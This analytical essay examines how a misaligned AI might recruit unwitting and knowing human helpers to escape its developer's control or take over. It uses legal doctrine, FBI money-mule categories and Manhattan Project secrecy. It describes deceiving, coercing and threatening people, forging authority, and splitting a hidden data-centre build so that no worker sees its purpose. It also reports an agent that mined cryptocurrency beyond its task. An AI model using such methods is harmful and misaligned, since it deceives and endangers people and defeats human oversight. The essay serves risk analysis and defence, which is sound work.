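# Unwitting and Knowing Human Helpers of a Misaligned AI

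## Why a misaligned AI would need people

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Small cases already exist. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal study of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the people they hire, mentions one at the Chinese company Alibaba. During its training, an agent hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency, which was neither part of its task nor needed for it.

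In the extreme case, a takeover, AI systems gain control over society and people can no longer take it back. One system might do this alone, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also includes a world where many AI systems compete and bargain with one another and people no longer have a say. He connects misalignment to takeover by arguing that power is useful for almost any goal. More money, more computers and staying switched on will usually help a system do whatever it is trying to do. If people would reject its goals, it also has to deal with their opposition.

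Researchers disagree about whether any of this will happen. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it a year later to more than 10%, and he calls the estimate highly unstable. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that if AI improves gradually, people should see milder failures well before a disastrous one and should stop building systems that fail that way. Carlsmith replies that people may notice a problem without being able to solve it, and that a more capable system would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. Still, he thinks people might well contain even quite harmful attempts. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) asks only whether AI systems could win if they turned on people, not whether they ever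 would.

If an AI system did want control, what would it be unable to do without human help?

### What software cannot do alone

A misaligned AI would probably not need people to think for it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first AI system with roughly human abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. But all of those copies would be software running on machines that other people own and can shut off. They could not own or sign for anything, repair the machines they run on, or go anywhere, and they would hold no office that gives them the right to give orders.

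A misaligned AI would need a person or organisation to hold property for it. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, which in practice means a human being or an organisation such as a company. AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood by statute. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin list specific prohibitions, including on owning property and holding corporate office. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* applies to any software or machine "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which would seem to include every chatbot on the market. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without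 an Exit* (2026).

Lacking legal personhood hinders a misaligned AI less than it might seem to, though, because software can act under another party's name. Krook points out that an agent needs only a user's card details or login to message workers on a hiring platform, fill in the forms and pay them. The state bans also leave open whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is itself a legal person, though somebody would presumably still have to found it. Karnofsky describes a strategy in which people working for the AI rent servers and acquire property for it. Because the premises officially belong to those people, the authorities have difficulty seeing that anything is wrong. The AI needs a name for the paperwork, which one person can supply in an afternoon, perhaps believing that the business is an ordinary one.

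A misaligned AI would need people to keep its hardware running, because disks fail, cooling systems leak, and power stations need crews. Carlsmith observes that a single chip factory costs billions of dollars and that much of science depends on laboratories, workers and physical experiments, all of which are hard to hide. He also expects automated factories, vehicles and electrical grids to be much easier for a misaligned system to control than ones that need people to run them. The amount of human labour an AI would need therefore shrinks as more of the economy is automated, and Carlsmith thinks much more of it may be automated by the time such systems exist.

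A misaligned AI would also need people for miscellaneous physical errands. Krook writes that an AI agent that hires a person gains that person's ability to drive, carry things, meet someone face to face, and even smell whether food has gone off. He is arguing against earlier writers who assumed that AI could not commit physical crimes until advanced robots existed.

Authority is harder to hire, because banks, ministries and armies act on instructions from people who hold particular positions, and an AI holds none. An AI could forge an instruction, and everyone who obeyed it would be helping without knowing it. Carlsmith includes impersonating humans among the ways a system might conceal what it is doing. An AI could also gain influence over a person who has the authority to give the instruction. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might threaten political leaders and the chief executives of companies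 that run large numbers of AI systems. An official under the AI's influence would confirm the order if somebody called to check, while the same call would expose a forgery.

### How far robots have closed the gap

Robots could in time do the physical part of this work, and they have advanced quickly. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's association, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9% on the year before. But that is only 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, or about one for every 66. Even South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has only about one for every nine. Most of these robots are arms that repeat one job where engineers installed them, so they couldn't cross a city to fix a broken server.

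Humanoid robots would be more useful to an AI that needed odd jobs done, since they could in principle use the doors and tools that people use. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, against about 18,500 in all of 2025. But about 70% of the 2026 shipments went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres, which leaves perhaps 7,500 for real work. One model, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia, and Figure AI's robots spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Sellers notes that each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area.

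Within such an area the machines can now be quite reliable. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a robot-control model that Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes as the company's most capable of its type. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. One DeepMind model kept track of the job while the new one moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind has not disclosed how long the trial ran or how many attempts it included.

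Robots succeed less often outside a prepared workplace. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure AI's humanoids completed 56% of their trials at household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes that were new to them. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%, so there is no reason to think 56% is a ceiling. For now, however, repairing a rack of servers in a rented warehouse is probably more like working in an unfamiliar home than in a prepared workplace.

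A misaligned AI could use a robot without being a robotics model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how well language models control robots and found that success depended mostly on how the model was connected to the robot. Models that had to drive the joints themselves mostly failed. When they supervised a controller that engineers had trained beforehand, they completed real navigation and handling tasks, and newer models were substantially better at adjusting when something went wrong. An AI that gained access to a robot with a good controller could therefore already do some physical tasks, but it would have difficulty finding such a robot in the right place.

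Forecasts for humanoid robots over the next few years vary widely. IDC expects manufacturers worldwide to ship more than 750,000 a year by 2030. Elon Musk has talked of Tesla alone building 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, though he says reaching that rate will take at least a year. The research firm Gartner predicts that through 2028 fewer than 20 companies will bring humanoids into full production use in factories and supply chains. Investors may also be losing interest. Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock listing, and Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid makers, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Unless Tesla reaches Musk's target soon, an AI that wanted something carried, wired or repaired in an ordinary building would for some years mostly need a person to do it.

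And robots do nothing about the paperwork. A robot could carry the lease to the landlord, but it could not be the tenant.

### Two couriers

A courier might accept a $40 job through an app to collect a parcel from a shop and leave it at a storage unit across town. The courier has never heard of the sender and doesn't know that the parcel holds parts for a server on which an AI system plans to run a copy of itself, outside its developer's control. Another courier might deliver the same parcel knowing that an AI sent it and what the server is for, and hoping that the plan works.

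Both are helpers, meaning people whose actions advance an AI's plan, whatever they know or want. The man with the app is an unwitting helper, someone who does not know what the work serves. His colleague is a knowing helper, someone who knows that an AI is behind the work and what the AI means to achieve, and helps anyway. The first man would still be an unwitting helper if the app had told him that his customer was an AI, because many AI agents run harmless errands for their users and he would not know what this errand was for.

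On an ordinary day, nobody could tell an unwitting courier's delivery from a knowing courier's. If the storage unit is locked, the unwitting courier calls the customer. If a police officer asks what is in the box, the unwitting courier lets the officer open it, while the knowing courier has a cover story ready for problems like these.

Writers on AI risk already distinguish loosely between unwitting and knowing helpers. Karnofsky imagines AIs working with "(unwitting, or allied) humans" to manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden back doors that would later let the AIs take control of them. People would thus help build the machines that could make AI self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand itself and the machines it controls without human labour. Karnofsky's wording is not quite consistent, since elsewhere in the post he names deception as one way to recruit "human allies",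 and some of those allies would presumably not know whom they were helping.

Krook makes a similar distinction, describing the workers an AI agent might hire for a crime as "unwitting (or complicit) participants". The difference matters to him because a worker's guilt in law depends largely on what the worker knew. Carlsmith does not make this distinction and instead lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI might obtain human labour. These methods do not divide neatly between unwitting and knowing helpers. Payment can work on both, but a promise of a good position under the new rulers can only tempt someone who knows that new rulers are coming.

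The difference between the couriers raises three questions. The largest is which kind a takeover would need. Perhaps many people, each doing a small and innocent-looking job, could together give an AI everything it lacks, or perhaps at some point it must have people who know what they are doing and stay loyal when others object. The answer depends on the second question, which is how well task splitting works. Task splitting means dividing a project into jobs for different people so that no one sees the whole. How does it hide a purpose from the people carrying it out, and are there purposes it cannot hide? The third question is whether wariness protects anyone. The courier with the app could be someone who distrusts AI, would refuse outright to help one against other people, and so feels safe from recruitment.

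## What a helper may know and not know

The courier with the app knew neither that his customer was an AI nor what the parcel was for. A helper can easily know one of these facts without the other. Someone who takes an errand through RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people, can expect the client to be a machine but may not know what the errand is for. A member of a criminal gang may know exactly what a job is for but, having never met the boss, not know that the boss is an AI.

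| | Knows what the work serves | Does not know what the work serves |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that an AI is asking | A technician installs servers in a warehouse, knowing that an AI has escaped its developer and will run on them. | A gig worker photographs the back doors of an office building for an AI agent and supposes that it is planning deliveries. |
| Does not know that an AI is asking | An army officer joins a plot to overthrow the government, on the orders of a general whose messages an AI is writing. | An accountant registers a company for a client she knows only by email and takes for an ordinary importer. |

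The technician is a knowing helper, and the gig worker and the accountant are both unwitting.

The officer is harder to classify. He isn't a knowing helper, because he doesn't know an AI is involved, but "unwitting" would be an odd word for a man who has agreed to commit treason. He will keep the secret and lie to investigators as readily as the technician would. But he joined to put a general in power, so he might change sides if he found out that an AI was writing the general's messages. Because he doesn't know who is asking for his help, he also doesn't know part of the purpose, namely who would rule afterwards.

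A job can also serve several purposes, each leading to the next. The courier's parcel supplies a server, the server runs a copy of an AI, and the copy may be one step towards a takeover. The courier could know only about the server. Where to draw the line between knowing and unknowing helpers is therefore partly a choice. A sensible rule is to count helpers as knowing if they know the fact that would make most people refuse the job. For the courier, that fact is that the AI would be running outside anyone's control. Criminal courts have had to draw a similar line for centuries when deciding which contributors to a crime knew enough to be guilty of it.

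### What courts count as knowing

In criminal law, an innocent agent is someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. Courts treat the agent's act as the act of whoever arranged it. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for lawyers, gives the example of a dupe who fetches another person's goods from a storeroom for a thief. The theft is complete when the dupe collects the goods, and the thief is guilty of it without having touched them. Similarly, a drug importer commits the offence when an unsuspecting traveller carries the drugs into the country.

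The person who carries out a crime may not be the one the criminal chose. In an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, said it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder even though she had never asked the boy to do anything.

Krook applies this doctrine to workers who take jobs from AI agents. He imagines a user who gets round an agent's safeguards and has it plan a terrorist attack. The agent pays one person to rent storage space, another to buy a backpack and another to buy tickets to a big sporting event. Each errand is legal, and a worker who knows about only one of them is an innocent agent. In another example, a worker gives an agent's user firearms training before the user robs a bank. If the agent has told the worker about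 the robbery, the worker can be guilty too. Krook takes the threshold for knowledge from *Johnson v Youden*, a 1950 English judgment under which a helper must "at least know the essential matters which constitute the principal offence".

This test is the same whether or not the client is an AI. Krook points out that a court can convict a helper even when it cannot convict whoever set the task, so if a worker knew about the robbery, it would be no defense that a machine had hired him. Presumably it would also be no defense that he had thought the machine was a person. A court would therefore look only at the columns of the table.

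Courts also consider whether a helper knew of a crime, which is not quite the same as knowing an AI's purpose. A landlord might rent a warehouse to the technician, knowing that an escaped AI would run there and hoping that it would one day govern the country. He would be a knowing helper, but whether he had broken any law would depend on what the AI had done to get there and what local statutes covered.

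The best-known case on innocent agents is *R v Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s. Crofts's *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* (2013) reprints much of the original report. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman, and he gave her a roasted apple with arsenic in it. She ate a little and handed the rest to their daughter Eleanor, who was about three. Saunders watched the child eat and did not take the apple away, because he was afraid of being suspected. His wife recovered and Eleanor died. The judges found Saunders guilty of murdering his daughter, but held that his wife, "because ignorant, is not guilty". Crofts notes that they argued the point before accepting her innocence.

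Krook's account agrees with the original report about the wife, but he makes an error about his other main example, *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975). Leak arranged for his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent, though Cogan believed that she did. The trial court convicted Cogan of rape because it found his belief unreasonable, and he won only on appeal, as Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak* records, whereas Krook writes that he was not charged. The appeal judges still held Leak responsible, writing in *Regina v Cogan and Another* that he was using Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

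The correction matters because the trial court and the appeal court disagreed about whether a belief that nobody should have held can still count as not knowing, and the same question arises for an AI's helpers. English law on rape now requires a belief in consent to be reasonable. But for predicting what a helper will do, an honest belief counts as not knowing, however unreasonable it is. An accountant who sincerely believes a ridiculous story about an importer will still be shocked to learn the truth.

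### Knowing the plan but not the outcome

Alexander Archer, who helped Saunders, knew a good deal more than Saunders's wife did. He advised Saunders to use poison, bought it and handed it over. He knew whom he was helping and what the poison was for, but he did not know that it would kill Eleanor, a child neither man had planned to harm. The judges acquitted him over her death, but they seem to have been uneasy about it. *Examining Intent through the Lens of Complicity* (Eldar, 2015) recounts that the court delayed publishing the acquittal so that Archer could seek a pardon and the decision would not become a precedent.

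Legal scholars still disagree about whether the judges were right. David Lanham thinks they were wrong, since the child's death followed directly from the attempt on her mother. Eldar puts more weight on Saunders letting the child die. He argues that this was a new decision to kill someone else, a crime Archer had not joined. If Saunders had tried and failed to save his daughter, her death would have been an accident of the original plan, and Eldar would hold Archer responsible as well.

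Someone who knowingly helps an AI could easily end up where Archer did. Suppose an AI promises a politician that it will keep her party in power for good, and means it. She knows that she is dealing with an AI and what it is trying to do, so she gets it access to government computers. Two years later the AI no longer needs a party and dismisses her along with everyone else. She understood the plan but misjudged what would follow. Similarly, the peoples who joined Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs later came under Spanish rule. Her forecast was also harder than most, because she probably had little information beyond what the AI told her.

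If the AI was lying when it made the promise, she was an unwitting helper, even though she was part of a conspiracy, because she didn't know what her work was for. Whether she was knowing or unwitting therefore depends on what the AI intended at the time, and both she and anyone investigating her afterwards may be unable to find that out.

### Wilful blindness

Many helpers would suspect something without knowing it. A wilfully blind helper suspects that something is wrong and avoids finding out. The US Supreme Court borrowed this idea from criminal law and set out a test for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a French company's deep fryer. It bought the original in Hong Kong, knowing that a fryer made for sale there would carry no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design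 was a copy.

The Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha had done both. A person who only knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and one who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent.

English judges also require a decision not to look. In *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* (2001), Lord Scott compared the wilfully blind to Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there. The court found no such decision in this case.

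Most couriers who vaguely wonder about a parcel would therefore not be wilfully blind. But suppose the job pays $400 instead of $40, and the customer tells the courier not to look inside. If the courier thinks the parcel probably contains drugs and deliberately doesn't check, he is wilfully blind to drugs but not to an AI's escape, which he has never considered. Krook suggests that a worker's "don't ask questions" approach might be enough for a guilty mind, but that surely depends on which questions the worker was avoiding. An AI might even benefit from a courier's mistaken suspicion, since someone who believes he is working for a drugs gang already has a reason to keep quiet.

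Krook also expects that courts may come to require workers to take reasonable care when an AI agent hires them, for example before they accept a huge transfer of money. Workers who don't ask what a job is for could then be at fault, even though they don't know its purpose.

### How the FBI sorts money mules

The FBI has to make these distinctions because criminals use many people, known as money mules, to move stolen money. *Money Mules*, a 2019 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), sorts them by what they know. Unwitting mules do not know they are part of a criminal scheme. Witting mules ignore the warning signs or are wilfully blind, and may go on opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. Complicit mules understand their role, and some advertise their services or recruit others.

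Despite the name, the FBI's "witting" mules are closest to wilfully blind helpers, while its complicit mules resemble knowing helpers. That resemblance is only partial, because the FBI classifies mules by what they know about the crime, not by what they know about who is running it. If an AI were running the scheme, every mule could stay in the same class.

IC3 also observes that witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones. A woman might take what looks like a bookkeeping job, notice after a month that the money comes from strangers, and by then have spent her share of it. A helper's knowledge therefore has to be judged at a particular moment. An AI that kept using the same people would have to expect some of them to realize what they are involved in. Some would then stop, while others would prefer not to think about it.

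IC3's 2021 edition of *Money Mules* used the same classes and added fake jobs to the ways that criminals recruit unwitting mules. It also warned that mules face prison sentences, fines or community service "even if unwitting", which is hard to reconcile with the innocent agent doctrine. IC3 does not explain the warning, but one likely reason is that a mule who really knew nothing may have trouble convincing a court of it.

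### False causes and threats

Some unwitting helpers have been given a false reason for the work. IC3 describes mules who move money for someone they met through a dating site, believing that they are helping a partner. Like the courier, they don't know the real purpose, but they care about the work in a way he doesn't. A woman who thinks she is rescuing her fiancé from a crisis abroad may well lie to her bank for him. Someone who believes she is assisting a secret police investigation might hide the work from her family for months.

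So belief in a false cause can make a helper loyal and discreet even though she has been told nothing true. Unlike the courier with the app, she might refuse to let a police officer open a parcel, and the officer could easily mistake her for a knowing helper.

Coerced helpers may know everything and wish they could stop. IC3 warns that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence if the mules stop. Under Australian law, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department, someone who uses threats to make another person fetch stolen goods is guilty of the theft, just as if he had tricked that person into it. The person threatened may have known it was theft but had no real choice. A coerced helper who knows that an AI is behind the work and what the work is for fits the definition of a knowing helper, but she is a poor ally because she has good reason to go to the police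 once she feels safe.

Criminals also combine threats with lies. According to IC3, exchange students and new immigrants may receive emails from people posing as Chinese government officials, who demand payment and threaten deportation. A student who obeys is afraid of something that isn't real. An AI could use the same method on someone it had no power to hurt.

### What a warning can change

Anyone trying to stop an AI's plan would want to know which of these people they were dealing with, because a warning works by telling someone something they don't know. The courier would probably refuse to deliver his parcel if somebody told him it would help an AI escape its developer.

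A warning helps only if it tells the helper the relevant fact. When Saunders saw his wife giving the apple to Eleanor, he said that apples were not good for small children, and his wife replied that they were better for the child than for herself. Had he mentioned the arsenic, she would have taken the apple away. Similarly, a notice telling workers that their client is an AI would not help the gig worker at the office building, who already knows that and needs to be told what the photographs are for. It would help the army officer, who does need to be told about the AI.

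Authorities already use such warnings against money laundering. The US Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative* advises people who are moving money for scammers to break off contact with whoever is instructing them, keep any money they still have, and tell their bank and the police. This helps someone who has been deceived and is willing to believe the warning. Some people carry on regardless, as the mules the FBI calls "witting" do after their banks warn them. A helper who believes in a false cause may take longer to persuade, because the warning comes from a stranger and contradicts someone she trusts. A coerced helper needs protection more than information, but if the threat is fake, telling her so may be enough.

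A warning would have little effect on the technician in the warehouse. She already knew that the AI had escaped and what it wanted, and she agreed to install the servers anyway. To stop her, the police would have to convince her that the AI should not succeed, or lock her out of the warehouse.

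## How splitting a job hides its purpose

The courier with the app didn't know what his parcel was for, and he didn't need to know to deliver it. In most jobs, people can do their work without knowing what purpose it serves. Splitting a project into tasks makes its purpose even harder to see, because each person's part is too small to show the whole.

Suppose an AI wants a hidden data centre, a building full of servers that it can use without the authorities finding out. It divides the project into five jobs. A letting agent finds an empty warehouse and leases it to a small company. An electrician upgrades the power supply, and a separate firm installs cooling. A haulier stores some crates and delivers them to the warehouse. A freelancer unpacks the servers, bolts them into racks and connects the cables.

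Each job comes with an ordinary reason. The electrician hears that the warehouse will be a cold store, and the freelancer hears that a company is moving its computers out of an expensive office. The five work in different weeks and never meet. Each sends the client a result, such as a signed lease, an electrical certificate or a photograph of the finished racks, and only the client can put these together. The client is a hidden principal, meaning the person, state or AI that people are really working for but whose identity is hidden from them. Krook's errands, which are each legal but together add up to a crime, follow the same pattern.

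### What one worker can infer

Should the electrician have been suspicious? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to work it out:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The electrician starts with prior odds that the project is harmful, before considering the job he has been asked to do. He then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that job is in a harmful project than in ordinary business. The result is the posterior odds, which are how suspicious he should be after considering the job.

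Assume, for illustration, that there is one harmful project for every 100,000 ordinary ones, and that each of the five jobs is ten times as likely in a harmful project as in ordinary business. The electrician's job then raises the odds that he is working on a harmful project from 1:100,000 to 1:10,000. If he refused every job like this one, he would turn away 10,000 honest customers for each dishonest one, so he should probably take the work.

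Someone who saw all five jobs, and knew that one client had ordered them, would multiply the odds of harm by ten for each job, or by 100,000 in total. This exactly offsets the prior odds of 1 to 100,000, leaving a 50% chance that the project is harmful. Most people would call the police at that point. Splitting the project divides the evidence among five people, who can each do little with their share.

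To become strongly suspicious, the observer has to know that the jobs share a client. If they came from five unrelated clients, each job would raise only a faint suspicion, and the chance that any of the five clients was planning something harmful would be only about 1 in 2,000.

Multiplying the factors also works only if the clues are independent. Among harmful projects, and separately among ordinary ones, a client who orders one of the jobs must be no more likely than any other client to order the next. This is probably not true of ordinary clients, since anyone building an ordinary data centre needs a building, power, cooling and racks. The table compares independent clues with a case where this overlap means each job after the first only doubles the odds.

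| Jobs seen, all from one client | Odds of harm if the clues are independent | Odds of harm if each job after the first only doubles them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 2,500 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1,250 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 625 |

An observer who wrongly assumed that ordinary clients order each job independently would think the project was as likely to be harmful as not, when the true odds of harm were 1 to 625. If ordinary clients who ordered one of these jobs always ordered all five, the last four would add no evidence of harm, and the odds would stay at 1 to 10,000.

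A letting agent can learn very little about a client's purpose from the client's insistence on secrecy, because secrecy is common in the data centre industry. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports that technology companies planning huge data centres across the United States ask land sellers and public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. After a Mason County resident named Grosser turned down one approach, five months passed before officials said publicly that the county was being scouted for a data centre.

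An ordinary reason for a job lowers the likelihood ratio. A heavy power supply is odd in an empty warehouse, but a cold store needs one. If the electrician believes the warehouse will be a cold store, the ratio might fall from ten to two, which puts his odds of a harmful project at 1 to 50,000. Dividing the work more finely has a similar effect. If the client split the same project into ten jobs, each about 3.2 times as likely in a harmful project as in a harmless one, each worker's odds would be about 1 to 32,000, though someone who saw all ten independent clues would still reach even odds.

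### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the US government, is the best-known attempt to hide a purpose from the people carrying it out. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives its peak workforce as 125,310 employees, a figure from a once-secret personnel report. Many workers left and were replaced, so Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one in every 250 Americans, had worked on it by August 1945. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, had an average turnover of 20% a month. Several hundred thousand people must have left the project before the war ended, and most of them knew too little to reveal much.

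On the day the US announced the bombing of Hiroshima, Secretary of War Stimson (1945) wrote in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* that work on the atomic bomb project had been "completely compartmentalized" to keep it secret, and that only a few highly placed people knew the entire story. *Security and Secrecy* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) goes further and describes General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, as the only person who knew about all of it.

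Oak Ridge, a government-built town in Tennessee, had about 78,000 residents, including families. More than 22,000 people worked at Y-12, a plant there that enriched uranium by separating out uranium-235, the rare form that can explode. Smith, Y-12's historian, estimates that about 100 of them, all chemists, would have known they were working with uranium. Even the chemists may not have known about the bomb.

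The rest had ordinary reasons for their work. In ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025), Kenneth Nichols, the officer who oversaw the plants, recalls telling staff that they were making a catalyst for gasoline so that bombers could fly further, and adds that "we had several such stories". Ruth Huddleston, who adjusted knobs and switches at Y-12, heard only that the work would help win the war. She learned what the work was the day after the bombing, according to Moore in *The Calutron Girls*. Workers could also learn little from the product. President Truman said in his statement on the bomb, reproduced by TCC, a college in Virginia, that they saw great quantities of material going in and nothing coming out, because the explosive charge was so small.

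Some workers saw clues to the purpose of their work but didn't know enough to interpret them. Gladys Owens, one of Huddleston's colleagues, told Smith in 2004 that she had never known what she was doing, but that any pins in her hair would fly out and stick to the walls. A physicist would have inferred enormous magnets and might have guessed what the work was for, but Owens just thought it was a strange thing about the building. The likelihood ratio of a clue thus depends on who sees it, so a hidden principal gains from hiring people who know little about the field.

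Splitting the job was only part of the security, however. The project also relied on guards, censors, FBI background checks and workers who reported on each other. Smith describes a reunion where a man said he had been required to mail a card every week to the "ACME Finance Company", reporting anyone he heard talking about the project. About half the people in the room had done the same. Operators also noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs, according to *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (Lantero, 2018). Nobody knows how well splitting alone would have kept the secret. Even with the other measures, it reached the Soviet Union, whose most successful spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had to understand the bomb because he worked on its design.

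The workers at Oak Ridge also knew that they were working for their own government, in a war that most of them supported. Many would probably have carried on if they had known about the bomb. Huddleston later felt that she had helped to end the war, but she "kept thinking I had a part in killing those people". The project shows that a great many people will work for years without knowing what they are making, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so for a client they had no reason to trust.

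### Operators who outproduced the scientists

Y-12 separated uranium in machines called calutrons, which needed constant adjustment. Nichols feared he would need hundreds or even thousands of people with doctorates to run them. Tennessee Eastman, which operated the plant, instead trained young women straight out of high school. Each sat on a stool in front of a panel and turned knobs to keep a needle within a narrow range.

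Nichols noticed that the women were outproducing the scientists working for Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had invented the calutron. Lawrence said his people weren't trying. The two men arranged a contest, and the women won. Nichols thought they won because the company had trained them like soldiers, while the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of the dials. Lantero adds that the women simply called a supervisor when something went wrong.

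Once somebody has reduced a job to rules, workers need not do it any worse for not knowing its purpose, and not knowing may even help. But the women depended on people who knew much more than they did. Nichols recalled that Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they had worked out how to operate it, and only then handed it over so the company could train its operators.

### A computing group that sped up when it knew

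A group at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had the opposite experience. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took charge of the group during the war, describes it in *Los Alamos From Below*. The group used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had picked clever young men with engineering ability for the work but told them nothing about it. They finished three problems in nine months.

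Feynman persuaded J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, to get permission from the security staff for a lecture explaining what the numbers meant. In the next three months the group finished nine problems, nine times the earlier rate. The men worked through the night without supervision and began to invent better methods. They noticed, for example, that a mistake on one card spread only to neighbouring cards at each step, so instead of starting again they ran just the ten or so cards around the error as a small deck, let it catch up with the full deck of 50, and corrected the damage.

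Feynman gives nearly all the credit to the lecture, which is probably too much. The man in charge before him had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, and the group also learned to run several problems at once using cards of different colours. These changes would have raised output even if the men had still not known what their work was for. But the lecture probably made a substantial difference too, since the men themselves came up with so many of the improvements.

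Dividing a job and hiding its purpose can have different effects, which helps reconcile the contest with the computing group. Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman's colleagues tested the calculation on a room of women with mechanical calculators. Each woman did a single operation, such as multiplying, adding or cubing, and passed her card to the next. They worked far faster than people who each did every step, and matched the speed predicted for the IBM machines. Dividing the arithmetic therefore saved time. Keeping the young men in the computing group ignorant of its purpose wasted time because their procedure still needed improving, whereas the calutron operators had a finished one to follow.

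The lecture taught the men how the calculation worked and gave them a reason to care, since they now knew they were helping to fight a war. A misaligned AI could explain the work to its helpers honestly but invent the reason to care. Those helpers might then gain some of what Feynman's group did, while still having no idea whom they were working for.

### Where splitting breaks down

Workers who have to make choices need to know what the work is for. A cooling firm that believes it is working on a cold store will design a system to keep food cold, which won't suit servers that give off heat day and night. The Manhattan Project had this problem with its scientists, who rebelled against restrictions on sharing information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Oppenheimer insisted that weekly meetings and other exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems,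 and the leading scientists at Los Alamos shared what they knew. The project therefore had to rely on the loyalty of the people who could do it the most damage, including Fuchs.

Other faults appear only when someone combines what separate groups know. Feynman recalls that staff at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, however many instructions Los Alamos sent. The physicist Emilio Segrè went to look, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium in the same way. Enough purified uranium in one place can start a chain reaction that kills the people nearby. The Army knew this, but had concluded that the plant would never hold enough. It didn't know that water slows the neutrons that drive the reaction, so that less than a tenth of the usual amount becomes dangerous.

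Feynman later went to Oak Ridge, a trip that the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* also records. He found boxes of material stacked in two rooms, on either side of the same wall. Each room could have looked safe to the people working in it. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining them, and Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand". The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plant.

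Nobody on the factory floor could have foreseen this danger, and the officers who could see more of the project didn't know one crucial fact about water. A hidden principal who splits a job must foresee alone how the parts will affect one another. The warehouse floor, for example, might be too weak for the racks, but the letting agent doesn't know that racks are coming, and the freelancer has never seen the building plans.

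Workers may also share what they know. If the electrician and the freelancer met and realized that they had the same client, their odds would rise from 1:10,000 to 1:1,000, or to 1:5,000 if the clues overlap. That is still a weak suspicion, but it might make them look for the others. Five workers can form ten pairs, and a thousand can form nearly 500,000, so the chance that some pair meets grows quickly with the number of workers.

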